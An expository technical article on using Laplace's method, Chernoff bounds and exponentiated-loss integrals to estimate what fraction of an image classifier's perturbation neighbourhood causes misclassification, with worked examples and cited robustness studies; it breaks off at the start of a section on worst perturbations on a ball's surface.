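# Laplace-method estimates of how much of a neural network's perturbation neighbourhood is vulnerable

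## What does it mean for a fraction of a perturbation neighbourhood to be vulnerable?

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel it after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example, and much of their work is about whether one exists within a given distance of the original. A separate question is what fraction of the region within that distance consists of adversarial examples. Finding one does not show whether the fraction is a tenth or a billionth.

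Laplace's method approximates an integral when most of its value comes from the area around a single peak. For a classifier, it estimates the share of the perturbation neighbourhood where the network fails from measurements at the worst perturbation, namely how bad it is and how sharply the loss curves around it. The estimate combines ideas from asymptotic analysis, structural reliability (the branch of engineering that calculates how often bridges and buildings fail) and research on the robustness of neural networks.

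### A small classifier and its neighbourhood

The running example is a convolutional network that distinguishes aeroplanes from cats. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained it for *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They also trained one network for each of the other 44 pairs of classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network's input is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The network has about 1.3 million parameters and classifies 95.2% of the test photographs correctly.

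Adding a perturbation δ, another list of 3,072 numbers, turns the photograph x into x + δ. The perturbation set Δ holds the changes under consideration, for example every δ whose Euclidean length is at most a radius ε. Δ is then a ball in d = 3,072 dimensions with the original photograph at its centre. (Δ can also hold changes to the network's weights or internal activations, but inputs are the easiest place to start.)

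Two numbers measure the network's performance at each δ. The margin m(δ) is the score of the best wrong class minus the score of the right class, and the network errs when the margin is zero or more. The loss ℓ(δ) is a smooth penalty that grows as the network loses confidence in the right class. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. With two classes, this equals log(1 + e^m). Sutton and colleagues trained with squared error instead, but the definitions below work for either. The worst perturbation δ* is the point of Δ with the highest loss, and ℓ* is the loss there.

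The gradient of the loss is the list of its 3,072 slopes, one for each input value. The Hessian is the 3,072 by 3,072 matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change as the input changes. It shows whether the loss around a point is nearly flat, or drops steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. Attacks mostly use the gradient. If the loss were a linear function of δ, the gradient would be enough to determine the worst perturbation under any given measure of size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains how the answer depends on that measure. With Euclidean length, the worst δ points along the gradient. With the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single input value, the worst δ moves every value by the full allowance, up or down according to the sign of its slope.

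### The vulnerable fraction

Talk of a fraction of Δ needs a rule for counting. The reference measure μ supplies it: a probability distribution over perturbations, usually uniform, so that equal volumes count equally, or Gaussian. For a loss threshold τ, the vulnerable fraction is

p = μ{δ ∈ Δ : ℓ(δ) ≥ τ},

the probability that a perturbation drawn from μ pushes the loss to τ or beyond. Putting m(δ) ≥ 0 in place of ℓ(δ) ≥ τ gives the misclassified fraction. With two classes and cross-entropy the two coincide at τ = log 2, about 0.69, because log(1 + e^m) reaches log 2 exactly where m reaches zero. With k classes the match is looser. Every error has a loss of at least log 2 and every loss of log k or more is an error, but a loss between those values can go either way.

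Webb, Rainforth and colleagues proposed this probability as a measure of robustness in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). Their definition allows any "property function" that is zero or more when the network misbehaves, such as the margin. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir use "probabilistic vulnerability" for the probability p that the margin m is zero or more when the input is drawn from a chosen distribution around the clean image, and "probabilistic robustness" for its complement, 1 − p. Most papers report the complement, so a reported robustness of 97% means p is 3%.

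In practice, worst-case robustness depends only on whether p is above zero. A continuous margin that is above zero at one point is also above zero in a small ball around it, so the failures have volume. The exception is a margin that only touches zero at one isolated point, which would be a failure with no volume. Webb and colleagues use the example of a network that classifies objects in front of a self-driving car to explain why someone might want to know more than whether p is above zero. Nobody expects such a network to be perfectly robust, and it is probably too large for anyone to prove that it is, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy it.

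An attack can find the same worst loss for two models that have very different p. Suppose the input is two-dimensional, Δ is a disc of radius 1, and τ = 1. Both models have a worst loss of 3 at the same δ*, halfway between the centre and the edge, so a perfect attack returns 3 for both. Around δ* the loss falls as 3 − ½kr², where r is the distance from δ* and k is the curvature, until it drops below 1, and it stays below 1 farther out. If k = 25, the loss is at least 1 out to r = 0.4, which covers 16% of the disc, but if k = 2,500, it is at least 1 only out to r = 0.04, which covers 0.16%.

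In 3,072 dimensions, the same peaks differ in volume by a factor of 10^3072. Even the broader one fills only 0.4^3072 of the ball, a decimal with more than 1,200 zeros before the first nonzero digit. A compact, round failing region therefore takes up almost none of the volume of a high-dimensional ball. To fill a measurable share, a failing region has to stretch most of the way across the ball in nearly every direction.

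The average loss over the ball does not determine p, the fraction of the ball where the loss exceeds τ. A loss of 0.1 everywhere has the same average as a loss of 5 on 2% of the ball and zero elsewhere, but at τ = 1, p is 0 in the first case and 2% in the second.

How reassuring a small p is depends on how δ is chosen. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) argues for taking rarity into account, because training against the worst perturbation does not differentiate between perturbations and so tends to overcompensate for rare events at the expense of ordinary performance. This argument is reasonable for sensor noise but weak for an attacker who can compute gradients and go straight to δ*. Sutton and colleagues regard a network with a tiny p and a nearby failure as dangerous precisely because it looks so good in testing.

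### The fraction depends on the noise and the norm

No network has a vulnerable fraction until someone chooses μ, and the choice matters a lot. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, evaluated four standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with every input value free to move by up to 16/255. They drew the noise from uniform, Gaussian and Laplace distributions, and also from a distribution that they fitted to cause as many errors as possible, a mixture of Gaussians whose shape could depend on the image and its label. Subtracting their robustness scores from 100% gives the failing shares, averaged over the images that each network gets right without noise:

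| Network | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 2.8% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 23.7% |
| ResNet50 | 5.1% | 7.6% | 7.8% | 13.2% |
| VGG16 | 6.6% | 10.9% | 11.2% | 25.5% |
| WideResNet50 | 3.8% | 5.8% | 6.0% | 18.7% |

ResNet18 has the smallest failing share of the four networks under uniform noise but the second largest under fitted noise, so μ can change the networks' ranking as well as the shares themselves. A worst-case test doesn't help rank them, because AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, succeeded on essentially every image for all four.

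The choice of μ has to be restricted using knowledge of the application. Wang and colleagues prove that taking the worst μ from an unrestricted set of distributions gives worst-case robustness again, because a distribution can put all its weight on a single failure. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), a ResNet-18 for bowel-tissue images kept its accuracy on 77% of draws with altered colour saturation but on only 40% with motion blur.

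The norm also affects p, even when typical noise is equally strong under both norms. If each of the 3,072 input values can move by up to 16/255, a random draw from the resulting cube has a Euclidean length of about 2.0, as does a random draw from a Euclidean ball of radius 2.0. However, the cube's corners are about 3.5 from its centre. A flat decision boundary at distance 3 that faces one of those corners therefore cuts off part of the cube but misses the ball, where p = 0. Any quoted value of p should come with its norm, radius and μ.

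### Why random sampling misses small fractions

The obvious way to measure p is to draw N perturbations from μ, run the network on each and count the failures. When p is small, the relative error of this estimate is about 1/√(Np), so getting it down to 10% takes roughly 100/p runs. For one photograph, that means 10,000 runs if p is 1% and a billion if p is 10⁻⁷. Finding no failures in 2,000 draws only shows, at 95% confidence, that p is below about 0.15%. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises the related objection that a finite sample can make it probable that p lies below some cap but can't verify it. Webb and colleagues judged direct sampling infeasible for most real verification problems and turned to a method that approaches the rare event in stages.

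How small should one expect p to be? Suppose that the decision boundary near the photograph is flat, that it passes at distance a from the centre of a ball of radius ε, and that every point beyond it is an error. The failing region is then a cap of the ball, and Sutton and colleagues prove that under the uniform measure

p ≤ ½(1 − a²/ε²)^(d/2).

The boundary cuts the ball in a disc of radius √(ε² − a²), and the cap beyond it fits inside half a ball of the same radius. A ball's volume scales as its radius to the power d, which gives the formula.

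With a/ε = 0.1 and d = 3,072, the bound is ½ × 0.99^1536, or about 1 in 10 million. Integrating the cap directly gives about 1 in 73 million, so the bound is about seven times too high, a small difference on this scale. In three dimensions, the same cut removes 43% of the ball. In 3,072 dimensions, random noise will almost never land on an error even if it starts only a tenth of the way from the centre to the edge.

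Sutton and colleagues tested this on real networks. For each photograph that a network classified correctly, they computed the gradient of the loss, tried 256 step lengths along it up to a Euclidean length of 5, and kept the shortest step that flipped the label. For aeroplanes and cats, this attack succeeded on 86% of the test photographs, with an average length of 1.21. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations uniformly from a ball and scaled that ball to 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the length of each photograph's attack. They counted a photograph as susceptible if at least one of the 2,000 flipped its label.

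Noise affected 0.06% of the attackable test photographs, one out of roughly 1,640, whether it was the same size as the attack or twice as large. At five times the size, the share was 4.6%, and at ten times it was 32%. Larger networks showed the same gap between the attack and noise. On ImageNet, which has bigger photographs in 1,000 classes, the attack succeeded against a ResNet50 on 94.2% of the images, and noise ten times as large succeeded on 2.5% of those.

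So sampling does miss failures that a simple attack finds, but the flat boundary does not fit these numbers very well. At ten times the attack length, it predicts at most a 1 in 5,000 chance that any of the 2,000 draws hits an error, yet this happened for nearly one photograph in three. For one photograph of a cat, the attack had length 1.94 and 83 of the 2,000 larger perturbations (4.15%) caused an error. A flat boundary would have to pass about 0.6 from that photograph to cut off so much of the ball. The boundary may be that close, because searching along a single gradient direction gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest failure, as Sutton and colleagues point out. Or it may bend towards the photograph further out. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

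*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives further evidence that distance is not enough. It compared, image by image, the distance to the decision boundary with the strength of Gaussian noise at which 1% of draws cause an error. If every boundary were flat, the distance would always be 2.33 times the noise strength. The boundary did look nearly flat in two-dimensional slices through image space, but training on adversarial examples affected the distance more, while training on noisy images affected the tolerable noise more. The ratio between the two can therefore vary, so the shape of the boundary may matter.

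An attack takes perhaps a few hundred runs of the network and gives a candidate for δ* and its loss ℓ*. To estimate p from these without a billion draws, a formula would need the depth h = ℓ* − τ by which the worst loss exceeds the threshold, the gradient and Hessian at δ*, which describe how fast the loss falls in each of the 3,072 directions, and the density of μ around δ*. It would also need to account for whether δ* lies inside Δ or at its edge, because part of the region around a peak at the edge falls outside Δ. The formula would still have some error, because real losses are not exactly quadratic and a second failing region on the far side of the ball would add volume that derivatives at δ* do not capture.

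## What does an integral of the exponentiated loss say about the vulnerable fraction?

The vulnerable fraction p is the average over Δ of a function that equals 1 where the loss reaches τ and 0 everywhere else. This function is flat on both sides of the threshold and jumps in between, so its derivatives say nothing about how large the failing region is. Laplace's method needs a smooth exponential and therefore starts from another average, the exponentiated-loss integral

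Z(β) = ∫ exp(βℓ(δ)) dμ(δ).

The positive constant β, called the inverse temperature after its role in statistical physics, sets how strongly high losses dominate the integral. A perturbation with a loss of 3 counts about 7 times as much as one with a loss of 1 when β = 1, and about 485 million times as much when β = 10.

Z(β) gives a set of inequalities that bound the vulnerable fraction p, and knowing Z for every β determines p through a transform. Z(β) is not itself the vulnerable fraction, since it is at least 1 (cross-entropy is never negative) and does not involve a threshold.

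### From the mean loss to the worst loss

Taking the logarithm and dividing by β turns Z(β) back into a number on the scale of the loss, the soft maximum

S(β) = (1/β) log Z(β).

For small β, exp(βℓ) is close to 1 + βℓ + β²ℓ²/2. Averaging this and taking the logarithm gives

S(β) ≈ mean loss + (β/2) × variance of the loss,

so the soft maximum starts at the mean and at first rises in proportion to the variance. As β grows, it climbs towards the worst loss ℓ* and never passes it, because exp(βℓ) never exceeds exp(βℓ*). Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, prove the same limits for an average over training examples. For perturbations there is a small catch, which *Probabilistically Robust Learning* points out. The upper limit is strictly the essential supremum, the highest loss that remains after discarding any set of perturbations with zero probability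 under μ. For a continuous loss and uniform μ on a ball, that is just ℓ*.

The two disc models from the previous section, which share a worst loss of 3, show what happens in between. Suppose now that the loss is zero outside the peak. Inside it, the loss is spread evenly by area between 1 and 3, so Z(β) = 1 − p + p(e^{3β} − e^{β})/(2β), which gives these soft maxima:

| β | Broad peak (p = 16%) | Narrow peak (p = 0.16%) |
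|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean loss) | 0.32 | 0.0032 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.0036 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 2.52 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 2.93 | 2.88 |
| limit (worst loss) | 3 | 3 |

At β = 10, the soft maxima of the two models differ by 0.46. This is log(100)/10, the logarithm of the ratio of their failing areas, divided by β. At β = 100, the same ratio gives a difference of only 0.05.

### Bounding the fraction from above

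Wherever the loss reaches τ, exp(β(ℓ − τ)) is at least 1, and everywhere else it is still positive. Its average over μ is therefore at least p:

p ≤ exp(−βτ) Z(β) for every β > 0.

This is the Chernoff bound, a standard tool for tail probabilities. With cross-entropy loss and τ = log 2, the misclassified fraction is at most 2^(−β) Z(β).

Any β gives a valid bound, and calculus finds the best one. The logarithm of the bound is log Z(β) − βτ, and its slope in β is Z′(β)/Z(β) − τ. The ratio

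Z′(β)/Z(β) = ∫ ℓ exp(βℓ) dμ / ∫ exp(βℓ) dμ

is the mean loss when each perturbation counts in proportion to exp(βℓ). Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting. The slope is zero when the tilted mean loss equals τ, and this point is a minimum because the second derivative is the variance of the loss under the tilted distribution, which can't be negative. If τ lies between the ordinary mean and ℓ*, exactly one β satisfies the condition. If τ is below the ordinary mean, the best choice is β = 0 and the bound is a useless 1.

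On the disc, the best β is about 0.7 for the broad peak and 2.5 for the narrow one. The bounds are 77% and 13%, while the true values are 16% and 0.16%. The bounds rank the models correctly but are far too high, because a perturbation with a loss of 3 counts as e^{2β} failures rather than one.

The bound does better on the flat boundary from the previous section. Let the loss be linear with slope 1 on a ball of radius 1 in d = 3,072 dimensions, zero at the centre, with τ = 0.1. Then Z(β) is at most exp(β²/(2(d + 2))). Minimising the bound gives β = (d + 2)τ, about 307, and

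p ≤ exp(−(d + 2)τ²/2),

or about 1 in 5 million, compared with the true 1 in 73 million.

The missing factor is the tilted average of a quantity that equals exp(−β(ℓ − τ)) on failures and zero elsewhere. Multiplying exp(−βτ) Z(β) by this average gives the fraction p exactly. If the tilted losses are roughly normal around τ with standard deviation σ, and βσ is large, the average is about 1/(βσ√(2π)). Here that is 1/13.9, and including it brings the estimate to about 1 in 66 million, roughly 10% too high. The correction works because a linear loss on a high-dimensional ball has an almost normal distribution, which a network's loss is not guaranteed to have.

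### A lower bound and a transform

Z(β) also limits p from below. Failures contribute at most exp(βℓ*) each and all other perturbations at most exp(βτ), so

p ≥ (Z(β) − exp(βτ)) / (exp(βℓ*) − exp(βτ)).

With the best β for each model, the lower bounds on the disc are 2.6% for the broad peak and 0.013% for the narrow one. The inequality is guaranteed only if the formula uses the true worst loss ℓ* or a larger value. An attack returns a value at or below ℓ*, and too small a value can push the "lower bound" above p.

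To get p itself rather than a range, one needs Z at more than one β. Let V(h) be the share of Δ, under μ, on which the loss is within h of the worst. The vulnerable fraction is V at the depth h = ℓ* − τ, and grouping perturbations by their loss gives

exp(−βℓ*) Z(β) = ∫ exp(−βh) dV(h), with h running from 0 upwards.

The right-hand side is the Laplace transform of the distribution of h. Two different distributions can't have the same transform, so the whole curve Z(β) determines p at every threshold. However, small errors in measured values of Z can cause large errors when V is recovered from them numerically.

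Recovering V from Z is much easier when the shape of V is known. In the disc peaks, V(h) = 2h/k, where k is the curvature, and for large β the transform is 2/(kβ). A single value of Z then determines k, and V(2) = 4/k recovers the 16% and the 0.16%. Laplace's method also assumes a shape, which it takes from a Gaussian approximation around δ*.

### The volume of near-worst perturbations

V also controls how far the soft maximum lies below the worst loss. A share V(η) of the perturbations have a loss of at least ℓ* − η, so Z(β) is at least V(η) exp(β(ℓ* − η)). Taking logarithms gives

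ℓ* − S(β) ≤ η + (1/β) log(1/V(η)) for any η > 0.

For the broad peak at β = 10, η = 0.1 gives a limit of 0.58, and the actual gap is 0.48.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) arrives at this trade-off from game theory. The attacker picks a probability distribution over perturbations instead of a single δ, and tries to maximise the expected loss minus a penalty for straying from μ. The penalty is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The maximum is exactly S(β), and the tilted distribution attains it. If the attacker instead spreads evenly over the near-worst set, the expected loss is at least ℓ* − η and the penalty is (1/β) log(1/V(η)). S(β) must be at least the difference between the two, which is the inequality above. Meunier and colleagues prove a version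 for the whole training problem, with a factor of 2 on the logarithm, assuming that near-worst attacks have at least some minimum mass around every data point.

That mass can be tiny in high dimensions. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, bound the cost of the penalty when each of d input values can move by up to ε and the loss changes by at most G per unit of ℓ∞ distance. In the notation used here, where β is the inverse of theirs, the bound is

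(d/β) (1 + log(2εGβ/d)).

A cube of side r that contains δ* and fits inside Δ fills a fraction (r/2ε)^d of Δ, and the loss in the cube is at least ℓ* − Gr. Substituting these into the inequality for the gap and setting r = d/(βG) gives this formula. For a 3,072-value image with ε = 8/255 and a loss that can rise by at most about 3 between the centre and the edge, β must be about 220,000 to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1.

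The guarantee is pessimistic, but even gentler losses need a large β for the soft maximum to approach the worst loss. For the linear loss on the ball, the worst loss is 1, but the soft maximum is 0.05 at β = 300 and reaches 0.9 only at a β of roughly 60,000. The soft maximum at a very large β may therefore still reflect fairly ordinary perturbations, and in high dimensions whether β counts as large depends on d.

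### The integral in robust training

Several training methods use this integral or its tilted distribution. Li, Beirami and colleagues tilt the average over training examples, so that a positive β gives more weight to examples with high losses. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* states the same objective for perturbations of each input, as one of several compromises between average and worst-case training. *Tilted Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Li, Zhou and Bilmes, 2024) applies the objective to perturbations of the network's weights.

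All of these need the gradient of the soft maximum, which is the tilted average of the ordinary gradients. Drawing perturbations from μ and weighting them afterwards is wasteful, because most draws have low losses and contribute almost nothing. Langevin dynamics draws from the tilted distribution directly. The sampler starts at some perturbation, takes a small step up the loss gradient, adds a random Gaussian kick, and repeats. If the steps are small and numerous enough, it visits each perturbation roughly in proportion to its tilted weight. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (2021) derives such a sampler from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives each perturbation a momentum as if it were a moving particle.

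Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, train with Langevin samples from a density proportional to

exp(ℓ(δ) − (γ/2)‖δ‖²).

This is the tilted distribution with β = 1 and a Gaussian μ whose variance is 1/γ in each direction. They train on the mean loss under it, Z′(β)/Z(β), rather than on the soft maximum. If the loss were linear with gradient g, tilting would only shift the Gaussian's centre by g/γ, so γ largely sets the attack's strength. On CIFAR-10, with every input value free to move by 8/255, their network kept 57.2% accuracy under a standard gradient attack. They quote 56.8% for ordinary adversarial training with early stopping and 56.6% for TRADES, another well-known defence. The difference is small, but it suggests that averaging over bad perturbations can match training on the single worst one that an attack finds.

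The weight-perturbation results call for similar caution. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet18 reached 77.8% test accuracy with tilted training and 76.5% with sharpness-aware minimization, which trains against the worst nearby weights. With the same computing budget as tilted training, the best version of sharpness-aware minimization reached 77.5%. Tilted training used only three or five draws per training step, each made by taking one gradient step from a random start. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut doesn't guarantee a consistent estimate of the integral. The accuracy figures support the training method, but they aren't evidence that it measured Z(β).

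### Does β have a robustness meaning?

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* argues that the gradient of the soft maximum over perturbations becomes unstable at large β when training deep networks, and that β is hard to choose because it has no clear relationship to the robustness of the result.

The links to p do not remove the instability. At β = 20, a draw whose loss is 0.5 higher than another's gets 22,000 times the weight, so one draw can determine the whole gradient. Both papers on tilted losses prove that, even with exact integrals, the steepest curvature of the objective can grow in proportion to β. Meunier and colleagues' bound on the sampling error contains a factor exp(βM), where M is the largest possible loss, so the number of draws needed to keep the bound fixed grows like exp(2βM). *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (Qiu, Lumbreras and colleagues, 2026) describes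 the same problem in quantum computing, where the number of measurements needed for a reliable gradient grows exponentially with the tilt. Langevin sampling avoids the lopsided weights, but it works only if the sampler finds the high-loss regions.

The complaint about the meaning of β is partly wrong. If training brings S(β) down to c, where c < τ, the Chernoff bound guarantees that p is at most exp(−β(τ − c)). With cross-entropy, c can't be negative, and τ is log 2, the lowest loss at which an error can occur. So even when c = 0, the bound can only guarantee that at most a share ρ of the perturbations cause errors if β is at least log₂(1/ρ), which is 6.6 for 1% and 23.3 for one in ten million.

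The guarantee works in only one direction, though. At β = 1, the broad peak has a soft maximum of 0.80 and a vulnerable fraction of 16%. A model with a constant loss of 0.80 has the same soft maximum, but none of its perturbations reaches a loss of τ = 1. The best β also depends on how the losses are distributed, so it differs between photographs and shifts during training, and no single β corresponds to a fixed p.

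*Probabilistically Robust Learning* favours a method that specifies ρ directly. For each input, the method considers the lowest loss level that at most a share ρ of the perturbations exceed, and trains on an upper bound for that level, the average loss over the worst share ρ of perturbations. On CIFAR-10, it classified 88.6% of test photographs correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations, against 79.2% for ordinary training and 76.5% for tilted training. Tilted training did worse than ordinary training on this measure, but better against a gradient attack (8.9% accuracy, compared with 1.3% for ordinary training and 0.7% for the paper's method). The experiment set the tilt by cross-validation and did not match the tilted mean loss to a threshold, so it is evidence against tilted training as people have used it but did not test the matched version.

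Instability is the more serious of the two complaints when measuring a finished network, because the Chernoff bound holds for the true Z(β), not for an estimate. In the earlier example of the linear loss on the ball, with β = 307 and 2,000 draws from μ, the perturbations that dominate Z have losses near 0.1, which random draws almost never reach. A typical estimate of Z is therefore only a few per cent of the true value, and the "upper bound" computed from it falls below the real p. Plain sampling fails to estimate Z for the same reason it fails to estimate p, so a usable value of Z(β) has to come from another source, such as the shape of the loss around δ*.

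## How does Laplace's method turn the integral into a curvature formula?

When β is large, nearly all of Z(β) comes from perturbations close to δ*, because exp(βℓ) is far smaller everywhere else. An approximation to the loss that is accurate only near δ* may therefore be enough to calculate the whole integral. Pierre-Simon Laplace published this idea in 1774. The formula for Z(β) depends on whether δ* lies inside Δ, on the surface of Δ when Δ is a ball, or at a corner of Δ when Δ is a cube. In all three cases below, μ is uniform, so Z(β) is the ordinary integral of exp(βℓ) over Δ divided by the volume of Δ.

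### A worst perturbation inside the set

Suppose that δ* lies strictly inside Δ. The gradient of the loss must be zero there, since otherwise a small step along it would lead to a higher loss. To second order, the loss at a displacement u from δ* is then

ℓ(δ* + u) ≈ ℓ* − ½ uᵀHu.

The curvature matrix H is minus the Hessian at δ*. It has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and the loss curves downwards along the i-th at a rate equal to its eigenvalue, kᵢ. If u has components u₁, …, u_d in these directions, then uᵀHu = k₁u₁² + … + k_d u_d².

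All of these eigenvalues have to be positive, which is what it means for H to be positive definite. *Laplace Meets Moreau* (2024) lists this among the standard conditions for Laplace's method, along with a single best point in the interior and a function that is twice continuously differentiable near it. (The paper looks for a minimum rather than a maximum, which only changes the signs.)

Substituting the approximation into Z(β) gives exp(βℓ*)/vol(Δ) times the integral of exp(−½β uᵀHu) over the displacements that stay within Δ. If β is large, this function is already tiny at the edge of Δ, so extending the integral to all of space adds very little and makes it much easier to calculate. It splits into d one-dimensional Gaussian integrals, one for each eigenvector, and the i-th equals √(2π/(βkᵢ)). The product of the eigenvalues is the determinant of H, so

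Z(β) ≈ exp(βℓ*) (2π/β)^(d/2) det(H)^(−1/2) / vol(Δ).

In 3,072 dimensions these factors are too large or too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so a program would work with the logarithm:

log Z(β) ≈ βℓ* − (d/2) log(β/2π) − ½ log det(H) − log vol(Δ).

Katsevich and Katsevich (2026) explain in *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold* that physicists call this expression, without its last term, the mean-field approximation. The last term is there because Z is an average.

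The change of scale u = y/√β, which Katsevich and Katsevich also describe, justifies stopping at second derivatives. In terms of y, the quadratic part of the exponent is −½ yᵀHy, which does not depend on β. A cubic term in the loss is multiplied by β × β^(−3/2) = 1/√β, and a quartic term by 1/β. Both shrink toward zero as β grows if d stays fixed, but when d is also large, the Gaussian formula is reliable only if β is much larger than d².

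If μ is not uniform, its density at δ* replaces 1/vol(Δ). This works when the density hardly changes across the peak. For Gaussian noise with a small spread, the density changes a lot, so expanding around the nearest failure is usually better than expanding around the worst one.

The two disc models from earlier are a convenient test, because their exact soft maxima are known. Each has a worst loss of 3, with H = kI, where I is the identity matrix. The determinant is k², the disc has area π, and the formula reduces to Z(β) ≈ 2e^{3β}/(kβ). Taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives these soft maxima:

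| β | Broad peak (k = 25), exact | Broad peak, Laplace | Narrow peak (k = 2,500), exact | Narrow peak, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.012 | −4.1 |
| 3 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 2.52 | 2.52 | 2.06 | 2.06 |

At β = 10 the formula is correct to two decimal places for both models. At β = 1 it gives a negative soft maximum for the narrow peak, which is impossible for a loss that is never negative. The error arises because the formula counts only the peak, while almost all of Z at that β comes from the flat part of the disc. Cross-entropy is also never negative, so a Laplace value of Z below 1 is a sign that β is too small.

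### The ellipsoid of failures

The same quadratic approximation gives the vulnerable fraction without an integral over exponentials. A perturbation counts as a failure if its loss is within h of the worst, which under the approximation means ½ uᵀHu ≤ h. The points satisfying this inequality fill an ellipsoid centred on δ*. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of H, and the i-th semi-axis has length √(2h/kᵢ), so the ellipsoid is longer in directions where the loss curves less.

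The volume of an ellipsoid is the product of its semi-axes times the volume of a ball of radius 1, which is π^(d/2)/Γ(d/2 + 1). The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole numbers. The volume of the failing region is therefore

(2h)^(d/2) π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1) · det(H)^(−1/2),

and dividing by vol(Δ) gives the estimate of p.

For example, let Δ be a disc of radius 1, H a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, and the depth h 0.08. The semi-axes are √(0.16/4) = 0.2 and √(0.16/1) = 0.4. The ellipse has area π × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08π and the disc has area π, so p is 0.08. This value is correct only if the whole ellipse lies inside the disc, which it does when δ* is within 0.6 of the disc's centre. If δ* were closer to the edge, part of the ellipse could stick out and the formula would include area outside Δ.

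When Δ is a Euclidean ball of radius ε, the gamma functions cancel and the estimate is simply

p ≈ (a₁/ε) × (a₂/ε) × … × (a_d/ε),

where the aᵢ are the semi-axes. With 3,072 factors, this product is usually either minuscule or untrustworthy. For p to reach one in ten million, the geometric mean of the semi-axes has to be 99.5% of the radius. But a semi-axis longer than ε sticks out of the ball, so the long ones can't make up for many short ones without breaking the formula.

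The estimate is also very sensitive to its inputs. It scales with depth as h^(d/2), so if an attack finds a loss 1% of h below the true maximum, the estimate of p falls by a factor of about 5 million. Measuring every curvature 1% too high lowers it by a factor of about 4 million. These factors are less extreme than they look when p itself is 10^(−1000), but such an estimate is still at best a rough order of magnitude.

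### Why the integral and the ellipsoid agree

The previous section showed that exp(−βℓ*) Z(β) is the Laplace transform of V(h), the share of Δ on which the loss is within h of the worst. For the ellipsoid, V(h) = C h^(d/2), where the constant C contains everything that does not depend on h. Its transform is

∫ exp(−βh) dV(h) = C (d/2) ∫ exp(−βh) h^(d/2 − 1) dh = C Γ(d/2 + 1) β^(−d/2),

with h running from 0 to infinity. Putting C back in cancels the gamma function and leaves (2π/β)^(d/2) det(H)^(−1/2)/vol(Δ), exactly the Laplace formula for Z(β) without its factor exp(βℓ*). The extension of the Gaussian integral to all of space corresponds to letting h run to infinity here.

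The calculation also works in the other direction. If the failing region is an ellipsoid, any value of Z converts to p through

p ≈ exp(−βℓ*) Z(β) × (βh)^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1).

In the example with H = diag(4, 1), the Laplace formula gives exp(−βℓ*) Z(β) = 0.08 at β = 12.5. The conversion factor is βh/Γ(2) = 1, so p is again 0.08. Doubling β to 25 halves exp(−βℓ*) Z(β) to 0.04 and doubles the conversion factor to 2, so p stays at 0.08.

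So when the loss is quadratic, using Z(β) does not change the result. Z(β) is still useful because mathematicians have studied the errors of Laplace's method in detail, and because a sampler can sometimes measure Z(β) when the Hessian is unavailable.

The formula for Z also shows what the Chernoff bound, p ≤ exp(−βτ) Z(β), costs. The bound is lowest when the tilted mean loss, the slope of log Z(β), equals τ. Under the Laplace formula this slope is ℓ* − d/(2β), because each of the d directions lowers the tilted mean by 1/(2β). Setting it equal to τ = ℓ* − h gives the matching β:

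β = d/(2h).

At this β, the bound is (2e/d)^(d/2) Γ(d/2 + 1) times the true fraction. Stirling's approximation simplifies this factor to about √(πd). In the example, the matching β is 12.5 and the bound is 0.08e, or about 22%, which is 2.7 times the true 8% (Stirling's approximation gives 2.5 times). For a 3,072-value photograph, the bound is about 98 times the true fraction. That error is modest for so many dimensions, since measuring every curvature 0.3% too low would have roughly the same effect.

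For the disc models, with d = 2 and h = 2, this rule gives a matching β of 0.5, but the best values were 0.7 for the broad peak and 2.5 for the narrow one. The rule assumes that nearly all of Z comes from the peak, but at such small β much of it comes from the rest of the disc. The ellipsoid estimate doesn't require the peak to dominate Z. It gives both vulnerable fractions exactly, because the loss in these models is quadratic all the way down to the threshold and every failure lies within the peak.

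### A worst perturbation on the surface of a ball

The loss is unlikely to have an interior maximum in a small ball. Let M be the largest absolute second derivative of the loss in any direction at any point in the ball. The gradient changes by at most Mε between the centre and any other point in the ball. If the gradient's norm at the centre exceeds Mε, the gradient can't be zero anywhere in the ball, so the worst perturbation must lie on the surface. An attack with a small ε should therefore usually end on the surface, where the interior formula does not apply.

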